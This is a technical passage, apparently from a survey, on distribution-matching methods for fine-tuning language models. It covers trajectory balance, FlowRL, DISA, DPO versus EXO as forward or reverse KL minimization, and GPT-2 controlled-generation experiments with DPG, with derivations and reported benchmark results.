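The term log Z_φ does not affect the expected gradient because E_π[∇log π] = 0. On-policy trajectory balance therefore minimizes reverse KL, with log Z_φ as a baseline. If P is the reward-tilted target, this gives the same expected update as ordinary policy gradient training with a KL penalty.

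The learned log Z is inaccurate while the policy is still far from the target. The value that minimizes the loss on the policy's own samples is E_π[log(P/π)] = log Z − KL(π‖p). For example, if 5% of the base model's answers are correct and β = 0.1, this value is 0.5 at the start of training, while the true log Z is about 7.0.

### Training on other samples

The main practical difference from policy gradients is that samples can come from any source that covers all outputs. A policy that meets the condition has zero loss on every text, so the choice of source doesn't change the optimum, and importance weights aren't needed. If an old example is still stored from the mode whose share has fallen from 10% to one in a million, trajectory balance with the correct log Z gives it a residual of ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5. On-policy DPG would almost never sample such an example.

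Training on other samples minimizes the average squared log-ratio of policy to target over those samples, which is no longer reverse KL and is not forward KL either. If the network cannot represent the target, the approximation it learns depends on which samples we use.

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained on a mixture of samples from the policy, samples from the policy at another temperature, and earlier texts from a replay buffer. Since the policy could stop at any prefix, their loss compares two prefixes of the same text. It requires the probabilities of generating each prefix and then stopping to have the same ratio as the prefixes' scores. Z cancels from that ratio, so the loss doesn't involve log Z.

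Their simplest test was to have GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, generate a random integer between 0 and 100. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's answers and the uniform distribution from 3.37 nats to about 0.0001. PPO with a reward for valid numbers left the model's original preferences in place, which fits its objective because every distribution over valid numbers has the same reward. The test therefore shows that the GFlowNet could reach a target that PPO was never given.

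Hu and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with three or four numbers. The model wrote out intermediate steps and could use a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. The target distribution gave each chain of steps a probability proportional to the base model's joint probability of the chain and the correct answer.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
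| Supervised training | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The replay buffer started with 50 worked examples, which on-policy methods like PPO cannot use in this way. PPO also found chains that the base model scored highly but that made no valid use of the calculator. The gap therefore reflects the data and a poor reward as well as the objective. In classifying film reviews, the GFlowNet beat supervised training by 71.4% to 64.3% with 10 labelled examples but fell slightly behind, by 87.7% to 89.7%, with 50.

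Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL to continue prompts according to the tempered target a(y)^{1/T} with T < 1, which favours likely sentences. The trained model found likelier and more varied continuations than the usual search methods. This target can cause problems for long texts. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters towards tempered targets with an ordinary policy gradient, and the models' accuracy in mathematics became unstable. They attribute the instability to a preference for short outputs, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. When they simply maximized base-model probability, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 63.5% at its best checkpoint to 19.6% at the end of training. Leaving the end-of-text token out of the score kept final accuracy at 60.0%, so the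 fault lies mainly in the target.

### FlowRL

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning. They describe their method as matching the full reward distribution, and contrast it with reward maximization, which they blame for collapse. But they minimize reverse KL, because they can sample from the policy and not from the target. Their target is the reward-tilted distribution, which is also the optimum of PPO or GRPO with a KL penalty of the same strength, so in theory the methods differ mostly in how they are described.

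The practical algorithm departs from this theory. Answers could run to 8,000 tokens, and since log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens, the gradients exploded. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided the log-probabilities by the answer's length, n. They also rescaled the rewards within each group of eight answers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With r̂ for the rescaled reward, the loss is

w·(log Z_φ(x) + (1/n)·log(π(y|x)/a(y|x)) − r̂/β)²

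where w is a clipped importance weight for samples from a slightly older policy, and β is 1/15 in the notation used here.

Dividing by n changes the target. Holding r̂ fixed and setting the loss to zero gives

π(y|x) = a(y|x)·exp(n·(r̂/β − log Z_φ(x)))

so two equally good answers keep their relative probabilities only if they have the same length. Suppose the base model has two correct answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 1,500, each with a probability of 2.5%. The reward-tilted target treats them equally. At zero loss, the formula instead gives the short answer about 8% and the long one 92%, with practically nothing left for wrong answers.

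Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. With 7 billion parameters, the model reached 35.6% with FlowRL, 32.5% with GRPO and 32.0% with PPO. With 32 billion, it reached 48.4% with FlowRL, 38.3% with GRPO and 43.3% with PPO. But on the AMC 2023 contest problems, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. FlowRL beat all the baselines on three programming benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, where it scored 37.4% and PPO scored 35.1%. GPT-4o-mini judged the diversity of the solutions and gave FlowRL's nearly twice the score of PPO's.

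These gains don't isolate the effect of distribution matching, because FlowRL also changes the baseline, the treatment of length and the clipping. Removing the importance weight alone cut the smaller model's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, a drop nearly three times FlowRL's average lead over GRPO at that size.

### Estimating log Z before training

The true partition function depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. In *DISA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate it once, before training. For each of 17,000 mathematics problems, they draw eight answers from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and average the importance weights (a/q)·exp(r/β). They train a small network to predict the logarithm of this average from the prompt, then freeze the network and use its output in place of log Z_φ.

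They argue that errors in a log Z learned during training carry over to the policy, and that the learned log Z can't be checked separately. These errors matter when training reuses old samples. With fresh samples from the policy, any error that depends only on the prompt drops out of the expected gradient.

The exact value can even be a worse baseline than the learned one early in training. In the example with 5% correct answers and β = 0.1, the exact log Z of 7.0 gives correct answers a weight of about +3 and wrong ones about −7, while the learned value of 0.5 gives them +9.5 and −0.5. Both values produce the same average update, but if gradients for different answers have similar lengths, the mean squared size of a sample's contribution to the update is about ten times as large with the exact value.

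Eight answers are also unlikely to be enough to determine log Z. Under the exp(KL) rule, a target only 0.01 nats per token from the proposal would require about 22,000 samples for 1,000-token answers. Wang and colleagues checked their estimates against pools of 32 answers from the same large model, so their check could not detect an error shared by the whole pool.

The table compares the average accuracy of DISA, FlowRL, GRPO and GSPO on the six mathematics benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of tokens. All four methods used the same data and training software.

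| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GSPO | FlowRL | DISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4% | 32.8% | 29.3% | 33.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.7% | 49.4% | 62.7% | 64.8% | 65.5% |

DISA beat FlowRL by less than a point on both models. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it was 5.9 points ahead on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, but behind on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. FlowRL's lead over GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.4 points, compared with the 3.1 that Zhu and colleagues reported, which weakens the case for FlowRL. In programming, all four methods were within half a point of one another in average single-attempt accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base.

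Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of eight solutions to each AIME problem on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.90, DISA 3.72, FlowRL 3.40, GRPO 3.02 and GSPO 2.97. The order favours distribution matching, but the rating instructions were written for 16 solutions. Under a literal reading, the two lowest scores require at least 11 solutions to use the same approach, which is impossible with eight.

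The quality of the large model mattered far more than freezing log Z. When a 4-billion-parameter model supplied the offline answers, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 65.5% to 37.1%. The prediction network's validation error stayed about equally low, so it could not be used to detect that the labels had become useless. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier labels. If log Z is far off for a prompt, the error pushes all of that prompt's sampled answers in the same direction, and these pushes cancel only on average.

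Training the base models directly on the large model's correct answers, about 120,000 in total, gave results 5.7 points below DISA on Qwen2.5-7B and 13.8 points below it on Qwen3-4B-Base. The 13.8-point gap uses an average of 61.3% for DISA, which is lower than the 65.5% in the main comparison. The supervised runs trained only a small set of added parameters.

Replacing log Z with the average reward divided by β takes less computation. The Kimi K1.5 and K2 models were trained this way, with each round's target tilting the current policy instead of the base model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what this shortcut optimizes. If training fits the squared loss fully to samples from one round, the error in log Z no longer drops out and acts as an additional penalty on large changes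 in probability. For a policy with 5% correct answers and β = 0.1, the exact target for the round has an accuracy of 99.9%, while solving their equations for the shortcut gives 57%. Xu and colleagues argue that these smaller steps make training less sensitive to estimates from a few samples, and they report better stability and accuracy than GRPO in mathematics. The benefit of a deliberately inaccurate log Z is hard to reconcile with the view that its accuracy is the main obstacle.

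### Where the cost falls

SMC leaves the base model unchanged and does most of its computation during sampling. A run with K = 100 generates about 100 texts' worth of tokens to return one sample from near the target. The user can raise K to get closer to the target without retraining, and the run also provides an estimate of Z. Learning the twists requires additional training, but a larger K can compensate for poor twists.

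A GFlowNet, FlowRL or DISA policy generates each text in a single pass, and any error left after training stays in the samples. Whether to train a policy or use SMC depends on how many texts we need. If training takes 800,000 samples, the number used in the GUARD experiments, the policy needs fewer samples in total than SMC at K = 100 once we generate more than about 8,100 texts. This comparison ignores the computation for the policy's training updates and for learning the twists.

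FlowRL needs little more compute than GRPO, since both draw eight answers per prompt and FlowRL's network for log Z has only three layers. DISA adds 136,000 answers from a 235-billion-parameter model. Later runs can reuse the resulting estimates as long as the base model, the reward and β stay the same. For a single run, an average gain of 0.3 to 0.7 points over FlowRL is small for that much extra compute.

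## Direct preference training as distribution matching

Rewards for language models often come from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. The standard method fits a reward model to these choices, then uses it to train the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs with an ordinary supervised loss. DPO is a form of distribution matching because its derivation starts from the reward-tilted target. Researchers disagree about which divergence it minimizes.

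### Solving for the reward

The Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into choice probabilities:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z})

Two answers with equal rewards each win half of the time, and a reward gap of 2.2 gives the better answer 90% of the choices. The next step takes the formula for the reward-tilted target, p = a·exp(r/β)/Z, and solves it for the reward:

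r(x, y) = β·log(p(y|x)/a(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β·log(p(y₁|x)/a(y₁|x)) − β·log(p(y₂|x)/a(y₂|x)))

DPO puts the policy π in place of p and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(m), where m = β·log(π(y_w|x)/a(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/a(y_l|x))

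The gradient raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), both with weight β·(1 − σ(m)), so a pair has less influence as its margin m grows. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the pairs cover every output, the loss is lowest when π = p. Training doesn't require estimating Z or sampling from the policy.

β still has an exponential effect. If people prefer y_w to y_l 90% of the time and β = 0.1, the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l) must be 9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion times as large in the trained policy as in the base model.

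Up to a constant, the DPO loss is the forward KL from the distribution of human choices to the distribution of choices that the policy implies. These distributions have only two outcomes per pair, so whether DPO also minimizes the forward KL over whole texts is a separate question.

### From one pair to K samples

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that it does. They draw K answers from the base model and define two distributions over these answers, one from the reward and one from the policy:

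p_r(i) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)/β)

p_π(i) = (π(yᵢ|x)/a(yᵢ|x)) / Σⱼ (π(yⱼ|x)/a(yⱼ|x))

Generalized DPO minimizes KL(p_r‖p_π), while efficient exact optimization (EXO) minimizes KL(p_π‖p_r). As the number of samples K grows, the average of π/a over the samples approaches 1 and the average of exp(r/β) approaches Z. In this limit, generalized DPO therefore minimizes the forward KL, KL(p‖π), and EXO minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π‖p). EXO then follows the same gradient as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without sampling from the policy during training.

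Original DPO instead raises π/a to the power β and doesn't divide the reward by β. In the limit, it minimizes the forward KL from the β = 1 target to a softened policy proportional to π^β·a^{1−β}. This divergence is also zero only when π = p, but it is not KL(p‖π).

Ji and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL divergence matters because an autoregressive network can't represent the target distribution exactly, so DPO spreads probability too widely while EXO captures the target's main modes.

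With one preferred pair, EXO can't give the rejected answer a probability of zero, because the reverse KL would be infinite. It therefore gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 − ε and the rejected one ε. With c = σ(m), the loss becomes

c·ln(c/(1 − ε)) + (1 − c)·ln((1 − c)/ε)

This is lowest at c = 1 − ε. DPO with the same softened labels would have the same optimum, since a policy can fit a two-outcome distribution exactly under either direction of KL. But the gradients differ. With ε = 0.01, the derivative with respect to m has magnitude 1.15 for EXO and 0.50 for DPO at the start of training, where m = 0. At m = −3, where the policy ranks the pair badly wrong, the magnitudes are 0.34 for EXO and 0.95 for DPO.

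The two losses also have different optima when raters disagree. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first of two answers. DPO's optimum is c = 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of m ≈ 1.39. EXO's optimum for the same labels is m = 0.6·ln 99 ≈ 2.76, or c = 94%. The reward gap is about twice as large, as if β were halved, so EXO's target on disputed pairs is more concentrated than DPO's at the same β.

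The earlier AA and BB example shows that little of the theorem applies to pairs. Minimizing reverse KL favoured one letter once β fell below 0.5, but when we train on pairs from the base model, the DPO and EXO losses are both lowest at s = 1/2 for every β. Reverse KL favours one letter because it weights each output by how often the policy produces it, whereas pairs from the base model have fixed weights. In this example, DPO behaves like forward KL, as Ji and colleagues claim, but EXO does too.

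### How EXO compared with DPO and PPO

Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts and reply helpfully in dialogues. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the answer people had chosen in the dataset.

| Method | Trained on | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 30.5% | 37.0% |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 55.0% | 51.0% |
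| Generalized DPO | Reward model | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| EXO | Reward model | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| PPO | Reward model | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Best of 128 samples | Reward model, no training | 60.0% | 63.0% |

EXO beat DPO by at least 11 points in every comparison, and when trained only on preference pairs, it performed about as well as PPO. On a third task, instruction following with a 6-billion-parameter model, EXO beat the next-best method by 10 points when judged by GPT-4 and by 5 when judged by humans.

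The main comparisons used the same hyperparameters for DPO and EXO. In the runs on preference pairs, the two methods still had different target distributions, so EXO's lead there may partly reflect a stronger effective reward.

A test with known rewards gives better evidence about the KL direction. When GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, generalized DPO with K = 4 gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the base model than DPO on pairs, but K = 8 was worse than K = 4. Ji and colleagues attribute this to forward KL spreading probability too widely. Their explanation fits their theorem, since a larger K brings the loss closer to true forward KL. However, the evidence comes from one task and a small model.

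### When both answers become less likely

The theorem assumes many answers per prompt, all from the base model and all with known rewards. A typical DPO dataset has only two answers per prompt, often from other models, and records which one was preferred. *BRAIn* (2024) connects DPO to distribution matching in another way, but with a similar restriction. It proves that its objective, which comes from Bayesian inference, reduces to DPO when there are two samples, both from the base model, and the preferred one gets all the weight.

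The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, relative to the base model, so a few pairs leave much of the distribution undetermined. Suppose the base model gives the chosen answer 10%, the rejected answer 10% and all other outputs 80%. One policy changes these shares to 19.8%, 0.2% and 80%, and another changes them to 0.99%, 0.01% and 99%. The ratio is 99 for both policies, so they have the same loss on this pair. If the first policy is the target, the forward KL from it to the second is 0.43 nats. Pairs that include the other outputs would distinguish the two policies, but a dataset may not contain any.

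Direct preference training can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a preference benchmark. In a small simulated problem, a related loss raised the probability of the chosen answers when there were few prompts but lowered it when there were many, and the lost probability went to outputs outside the dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the UltraFeedback dataset, DPO made chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this happened because UltraFeedback pairs answers from models of different ability, which are easier to tell apart.

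DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair while fitting the target with forward KL, even though forward KL is mass-covering, because the target itself can make both answers less likely than they are under the base model. If 5% of the base model's outputs have a reward of 1 and nearly all the rest have a reward of 0, log Z is about 7.0 at β = 0.1. Two mediocre answers with rewards of 0.3 and 0.2 are then about 55 and 150 times less probable under the target than under the base model. A drop in the probability of chosen answers is also harmless when the base model already matches their distribution, a. The average of log(π/a) over those answers, where π is the policy, is then −KL(a‖π), so any change to the policy lowers it.

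*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that DPO can move probability from chosen answers to answers with the opposite meaning. This shift could undermine refusals in models trained to refuse unsafe requests. If the reward favours refusing, the target distribution can't explain the shift. The paper traces the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented it. The failure therefore comes from coverage and generalization, not from the direction of the divergence.

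### The case for pushing answers down

Tajwar and colleagues classify DPO as mode-seeking, the opposite of what Ji and colleagues conclude. Tajwar and colleagues base their argument on how the policy changes during training. When an update lowers the probability of a rejected answer, much of that probability moves to outputs that are already likely under the policy.

They also compare the two directions for a policy with one adjustable score per output. With learning rate η, one gradient step changes each score, up to a shared constant, by

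Forward KL: η·(p(y) − π(y))

Reverse KL: η·π(y)·(log(p(y)/π(y)) + KL(π‖p))

Suppose the target gives texts A and B 45% each, while the policy gives A 4% and B 1%. Forward KL raises A's score by 0.41·η and B's by 0.44·η, while reverse KL raises them by 0.18·η and 0.06·η. Reverse KL favours the text the policy already produces more often, even though the policy can represent the target.

Tajwar and colleagues also conclude that reverse KL moves probability faster, but this depends on the starting point. Consider two outputs that the policy produces equally often, with target probabilities p₁ and p₂. According to the formulas, reverse KL separates them faster only if the policy's probability for each exceeds (p₁ − p₂)/ln(p₁/p₂), and forward KL is faster below that threshold. For targets of 45% and 10%, the threshold is about 23%.

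The experiments compared methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they lower the probability of some answers (a "negative gradient"). In a task that rewarded short answers, which were rare under the base model, sampling from the policy helped, and DPO clearly beat supervised training on the chosen answers. When the reward favoured answers of average length, which the base model already produced often, all the methods performed about equally well. DPO also beat supervised training on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. On the tasks where the best outputs were rare, the best method was on-policy DPO, which samples new answers from the policy, ranks them with a reward model and trains on the resulting pairs.

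These results support sampling from the policy and using negative examples, but they don't show that forward KL is to blame for the weaker methods. Supervised training on chosen answers minimizes forward KL to the distribution of chosen answers, which is not the reward-tilted target. If both answers in each pair come from the base model, the chosen ones follow

p⁺(y|x) = 2·a(y|x)·P(y beats a random base-model answer)

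Choosing the preferred answer from two sampled from the base model can at most double an answer's probability. If 5% of the base model's answers are correct and a correct answer always beats a wrong one, 9.75% of the chosen answers are correct, so a model that matched the distribution of chosen answers perfectly would still be wrong about 90% of the time.

*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) explicitly targets the distribution of chosen answers, although its training data also includes rejected answers. The same limit applies whenever the chosen answers are the winners of pairs sampled from the base model.

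Another of the weaker methods, offline reward-weighted regression, does minimize forward KL to the reward-tilted target. It weights base-model samples by exp(r/β), so it learns little when good answers are rare. On-policy distributional policy gradient (DPG) with a baseline, which Tajwar and colleagues did not test, minimizes forward KL using both on-policy sampling and negative gradients, so these techniques can be used with either direction of KL.

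### Opposite remedies

Later proposals agree that the two directions of KL behave differently but disagree about which to use. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) repeats the claim that DPO minimizes forward KL, treats this as a fault and uses reverse KL instead. *ADPO* (2025) applies forward KL to groups of answers, arguing that mass-covering makes training robust to noisy labels.

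The example with 80% agreement supports *ADPO*'s claim about noise, since forward KL recovered the 80% and EXO's reverse KL turned it into 94%. The results differ because forward KL averages the labels, while reverse KL averages their logarithms, which exaggerates the majority's preference. Mass-covering does not explain the difference, because both losses can fit two outcomes exactly.

*APO* (Wang, 2025) proposes a compromise that starts training with forward KL and shifts towards reverse KL only while the policy is improving and its confidence is well calibrated.

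### Preferences as evidence about a target model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) drops the reward as a starting point. It assumes that an ideal model p exists and that people tend to choose the answer to which p gives the higher probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = p(y₁|x)^γ / (p(y₁|x)^γ + p(y₂|x)^γ)

With γ = 0.5, an answer that is 100 times as probable under p as another is chosen over it with odds of 10 to 1. These odds follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of γ·log p. In DPO, by contrast, a choice is evidence about how much p/a differs between the two answers.

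Leaving out the base model makes the assumption hard to satisfy. If the target has an entropy of about 1 nat per token, a typical 200-token answer is e¹⁰⁰ times less probable than a typical 100-token answer. Even with γ = 0.1, people would have to choose the shorter answer with odds of about 22,000 to 1. Tajwar and colleagues note that preference data usually favours longer answers.

The paper derives three objectives from the assumption:

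1. Preference maximum likelihood minimizes −log σ(γ·log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x))). This is the DPO loss without the base model and with γ in place of β.
2. Preference distillation first fits a reward model to the pairs. It then minimizes the forward KL from the reward model's choice probabilities to those that the policy implies.
3. Reverse KL minimization also fits a reward model R, then maximizes E_π[R] + γ·H(π), where H is the entropy.

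In practice, each objective also includes a KL penalty, β·KL(π‖a). Adding it to the third objective gives standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) plus an entropy bonus. *Beyond RLHF* argues that RLHF needs the bonus. Without it, a fixed β keeps the policy from reaching the ideal model no matter how much data there is, and letting β shrink to zero makes the policy collapse.

For all three objectives, without the KL penalty, the paper proves that the forward KL to the ideal model shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of pairs. For preference maximum likelihood and distillation, the bound, up to a constant, is

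E_x[KL(p‖π)] ≤ (C/γ²)·ln(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies the training can choose from, and C measures how well the labelled answers cover those that the ideal model would write. The proof assumes that the ideal model is one of these policies and that its log-probabilities vary within fixed limits. The hidden constant can grow exponentially with those limits.

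The reverse-KL objective has a better bound, even though the bound is on forward KL. Its coverage factor multiplies only the term for the reward model, which may be much simpler than the policy. *Beyond RLHF* uses this to explain why RLHF often beats DPO. But comparing upper bounds doesn't prove which method has the smaller error, and these bounds are far too loose for real networks. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln|Π| is about 11 billion, so 100,000 pairs would give a bound of more than 100,000 nats before the other factors are included.

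The paper rejects minimizing forward KL to the estimated target directly as computationally intractable, because it would require the normalizing constant Z or samples from the target. DPG estimates the forward KL gradient from weighted samples, so the comparison is possible in principle.

The experiments compare each objective with its closest existing method. For preference distillation, that method is REBEL, which fits the policy's log-ratios to reward differences with a squared loss. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred summaries from two Pythia models to human references, averaged over three seeds.

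| Method | Reward model | 2.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | No | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| REBEL | Yes | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| RLHF | Yes | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse KL | Yes | 73.0% | 84.0% |

Each new objective beat its counterpart by 1 to 3.4 points, and the methods with a reward model beat those without one by more than 20 points. Preference distillation and reverse KL minimization were nearly tied at both sizes, although preference distillation matches choices with forward KL and the other method matches whole texts with reverse KL. In this task, the direction of the divergence mattered much less than having a reward model.

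Preference maximum likelihood also stayed closer to the base model than DPO did. For the smaller model, the distance was 31 nats instead of 64. The method's explicit KL penalty averages over the policy's own samples, so it discourages moving probability to unusual outputs that never appear in the pairs.

A second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were 44.7% for DPO and 53.2% for preference maximum likelihood, which don't use a reward model, and 52.0% for REBEL and 54.5% for preference distillation, which do. On Arena Hard, another chat benchmark, the methods without a reward model did better. DPO scored 45.1% and preference maximum likelihood 46.5%, against 39.8% for REBEL and 41.9% for preference distillation. The large advantage of a reward model in summarization therefore did not carry over to every task.

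## Comparisons on controlled text generation

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to write text with a chosen property, such as a particular word or a positive tone. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers used it to compare distribution matching with reward maximization. These results are now historical evidence, because most of the models had around 100 million parameters and the constraints were simple enough for a word list or a small classifier to check. The research teams also overlapped, since Marc Dymetman, one of the inventors of DPG, is an author of all four papers.

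### Seventeen constraints on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 separately on 17 constraints that every text had to meet. Nine required a single word, such as "Paris" or "restaurant". Four required at least one word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. The other four required a classifier to label the text as positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait. They compared DPG, trained towards the filtered target, with three kinds of reward maximization:

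- REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for texts that meet the constraint and 0 for others
- REINFORCE with the target's unnormalized score, P, as the reward
- PPO with the 0-or-1 reward and a KL penalty, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues

The main measures were:

1. Satisfaction, the share of sampled texts that meet the constraint.
2. KL(p‖π), the distance from the filtered target to the policy.
3. KL(π‖a), the distance of the policy from GPT-2.
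4. Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number. It detects repetition within a text: "performance performance performance" has a Distinct-1 of 1/3.
5. Self-BLEU-n, the overlap between each text and the other samples in sequences of up to n words. A high value means that the samples resemble one another.

A policy that always writes the same fluent sentence does well on Distinct-n and as badly as possible on Self-BLEU, so both are necessary.

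Plain REINFORCE reached its maximum constraint satisfaction early, but its texts became repetitive and moved very far from GPT-2. REINFORCE on P had the highest Self-BLEU because it converged on a few sequences. PPO with a KL penalty satisfied the constraints slightly more often than DPG on average, but its text was less varied and its training was much less stable. PPO's samples lacked variety in 5 of the 17 tasks. In the "very positive" task, two sentences made up 4,418 and 3,560 of its 10,000 samples. DPG stayed closest to both the target and GPT-2 and had the most variety overall. Its average constraint satisfaction was below 100% but still rising when training stopped.

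### How fair the comparison was

A policy can score better on some of these measures by missing the constraint. A policy that always uses "amazing" is at least 6.9 nats from GPT-2, while one that uses it half the time can be as close as 2.8 nats. Its texts without the word can also be as varied as GPT-2's own. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by counting how often each token occurred in 4,000 texts per task that all met the constraint. DPG still had the richest vocabulary, so its variety doesn't come only from texts that miss the constraint.

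Scoring by KL(p‖π) also favours DPG, the only one of the four methods that minimizes it. But with a 0-or-1 reward, the optimum of PPO with a KL penalty differs from the filtered target only in its satisfaction, so its forward KL is −ln(satisfaction). For "amazing", the optimum has a satisfaction of 96% and a forward KL of 0.04 nats at β = 0.1, compared with 13% and 2.0 nats at β = 0.2. With a small enough β, perfect training with PPO would therefore have scored almost as well as DPG on this measure.

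The choice of β therefore matters a lot, and Khalifa and colleagues list one setting for all 17 tasks. β started at 0.2, and the algorithm adjusted it to bring KL(π‖a) close to 6, presumably in nats per text. A KL of 6 nats is too small for "amusing", whose filtered target is 9.7 nats from GPT-2. At 6 nats, a policy can use the word in at most about 68% of its texts.

For common properties, 6 nats can be too loose a limit. A policy that always writes the same text y is −ln a(y) nats from GPT-2, so the limit permits complete collapse onto any text that GPT-2 writes at least once in about 400 samples. The two sentences that dominated the "very positive" task were standard appeals from news sites. Websites repeat such text word for word, so GPT-2 may have given these sentences unusually high probabilities.

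DPG also used larger batches, with 2,048 texts per update compared with 256 for PPO and REINFORCE, which may explain part of its stability. The collapse did occur, but this experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from the effects of β and batch size.

### Why satisfaction stopped short

To find out whether DPG was the reason some texts did not satisfy the constraint, Khalifa and colleagues tried supervised training on exact samples from a filtered target. They generated a million GPT-2 texts, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They used 500 of these for validation and trained on the others. The model with the lowest validation loss used the word in only 56% of its texts. Further training increased this share, but the model began to overfit.

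DPG's noisy weights therefore can't be the whole explanation. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a model like GPT-2 may have difficulty satisfying some constraints completely without moving far from its original distribution. However, the training sample had only 4,100 texts, and a larger one might have brought the same network closer to the target. A policy with 56% satisfaction is at least −ln 0.56 ≈ 0.58 nats away.

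They also compared DPG with two methods that don't maximize a reward. PPLM adjusts GPT-2's internal activations as it generates text, and CTRL is a 1.63-billion-parameter model conditioned on control codes such as a review rating. Each method continued each of five short openings, such as "The pizza", 100 times. The table shows how often a classifier found the requested sentiment. It also shows perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a separate GPT-2, so lower values mean more predictable text.

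| Method | Positive | Negative | Perplexity, positive task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 52% | 14% | 29.3 |
| CTRL, same sampling settings as the others | 28% | 16% | 76.5 |
| CTRL, its recommended sampling settings | 78% | 44% | 26.8 |
| DPG | 56% | 51% | 13.5 |

CTRL, with its recommended settings, did much better than DPG on positive text and somewhat worse on negative text. The perplexity scores favour DPG, which started from a GPT-2 of the same size as the one used to compute them.

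### Balancing biographies

The experiments with distributional constraints did not compare DPG with reward-maximizing methods, because a reward for individual texts can't specify what share of texts should have a given feature. They show only how far DPG moved the percentages toward their targets. The table gives the percentages before and after training.

| Experiment | Feature | Goal | Before | After |
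|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| 2 | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| 2 | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| 2 | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| 2 | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 3 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| 3 | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| 4 | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 5 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| 5 | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
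| 6 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| 6 | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which differs slightly from its text. For example, the text gives 35.6% for women in the first experiment and 10.0% for the initial share of art.

Every share moved towards its goal. In the first experiment, the share of women rose about two thirds of the way. Part of the shortfall may come from the target distribution rather than the training, because the loose tolerance for fitting λ allowed a target with only about 40% women.

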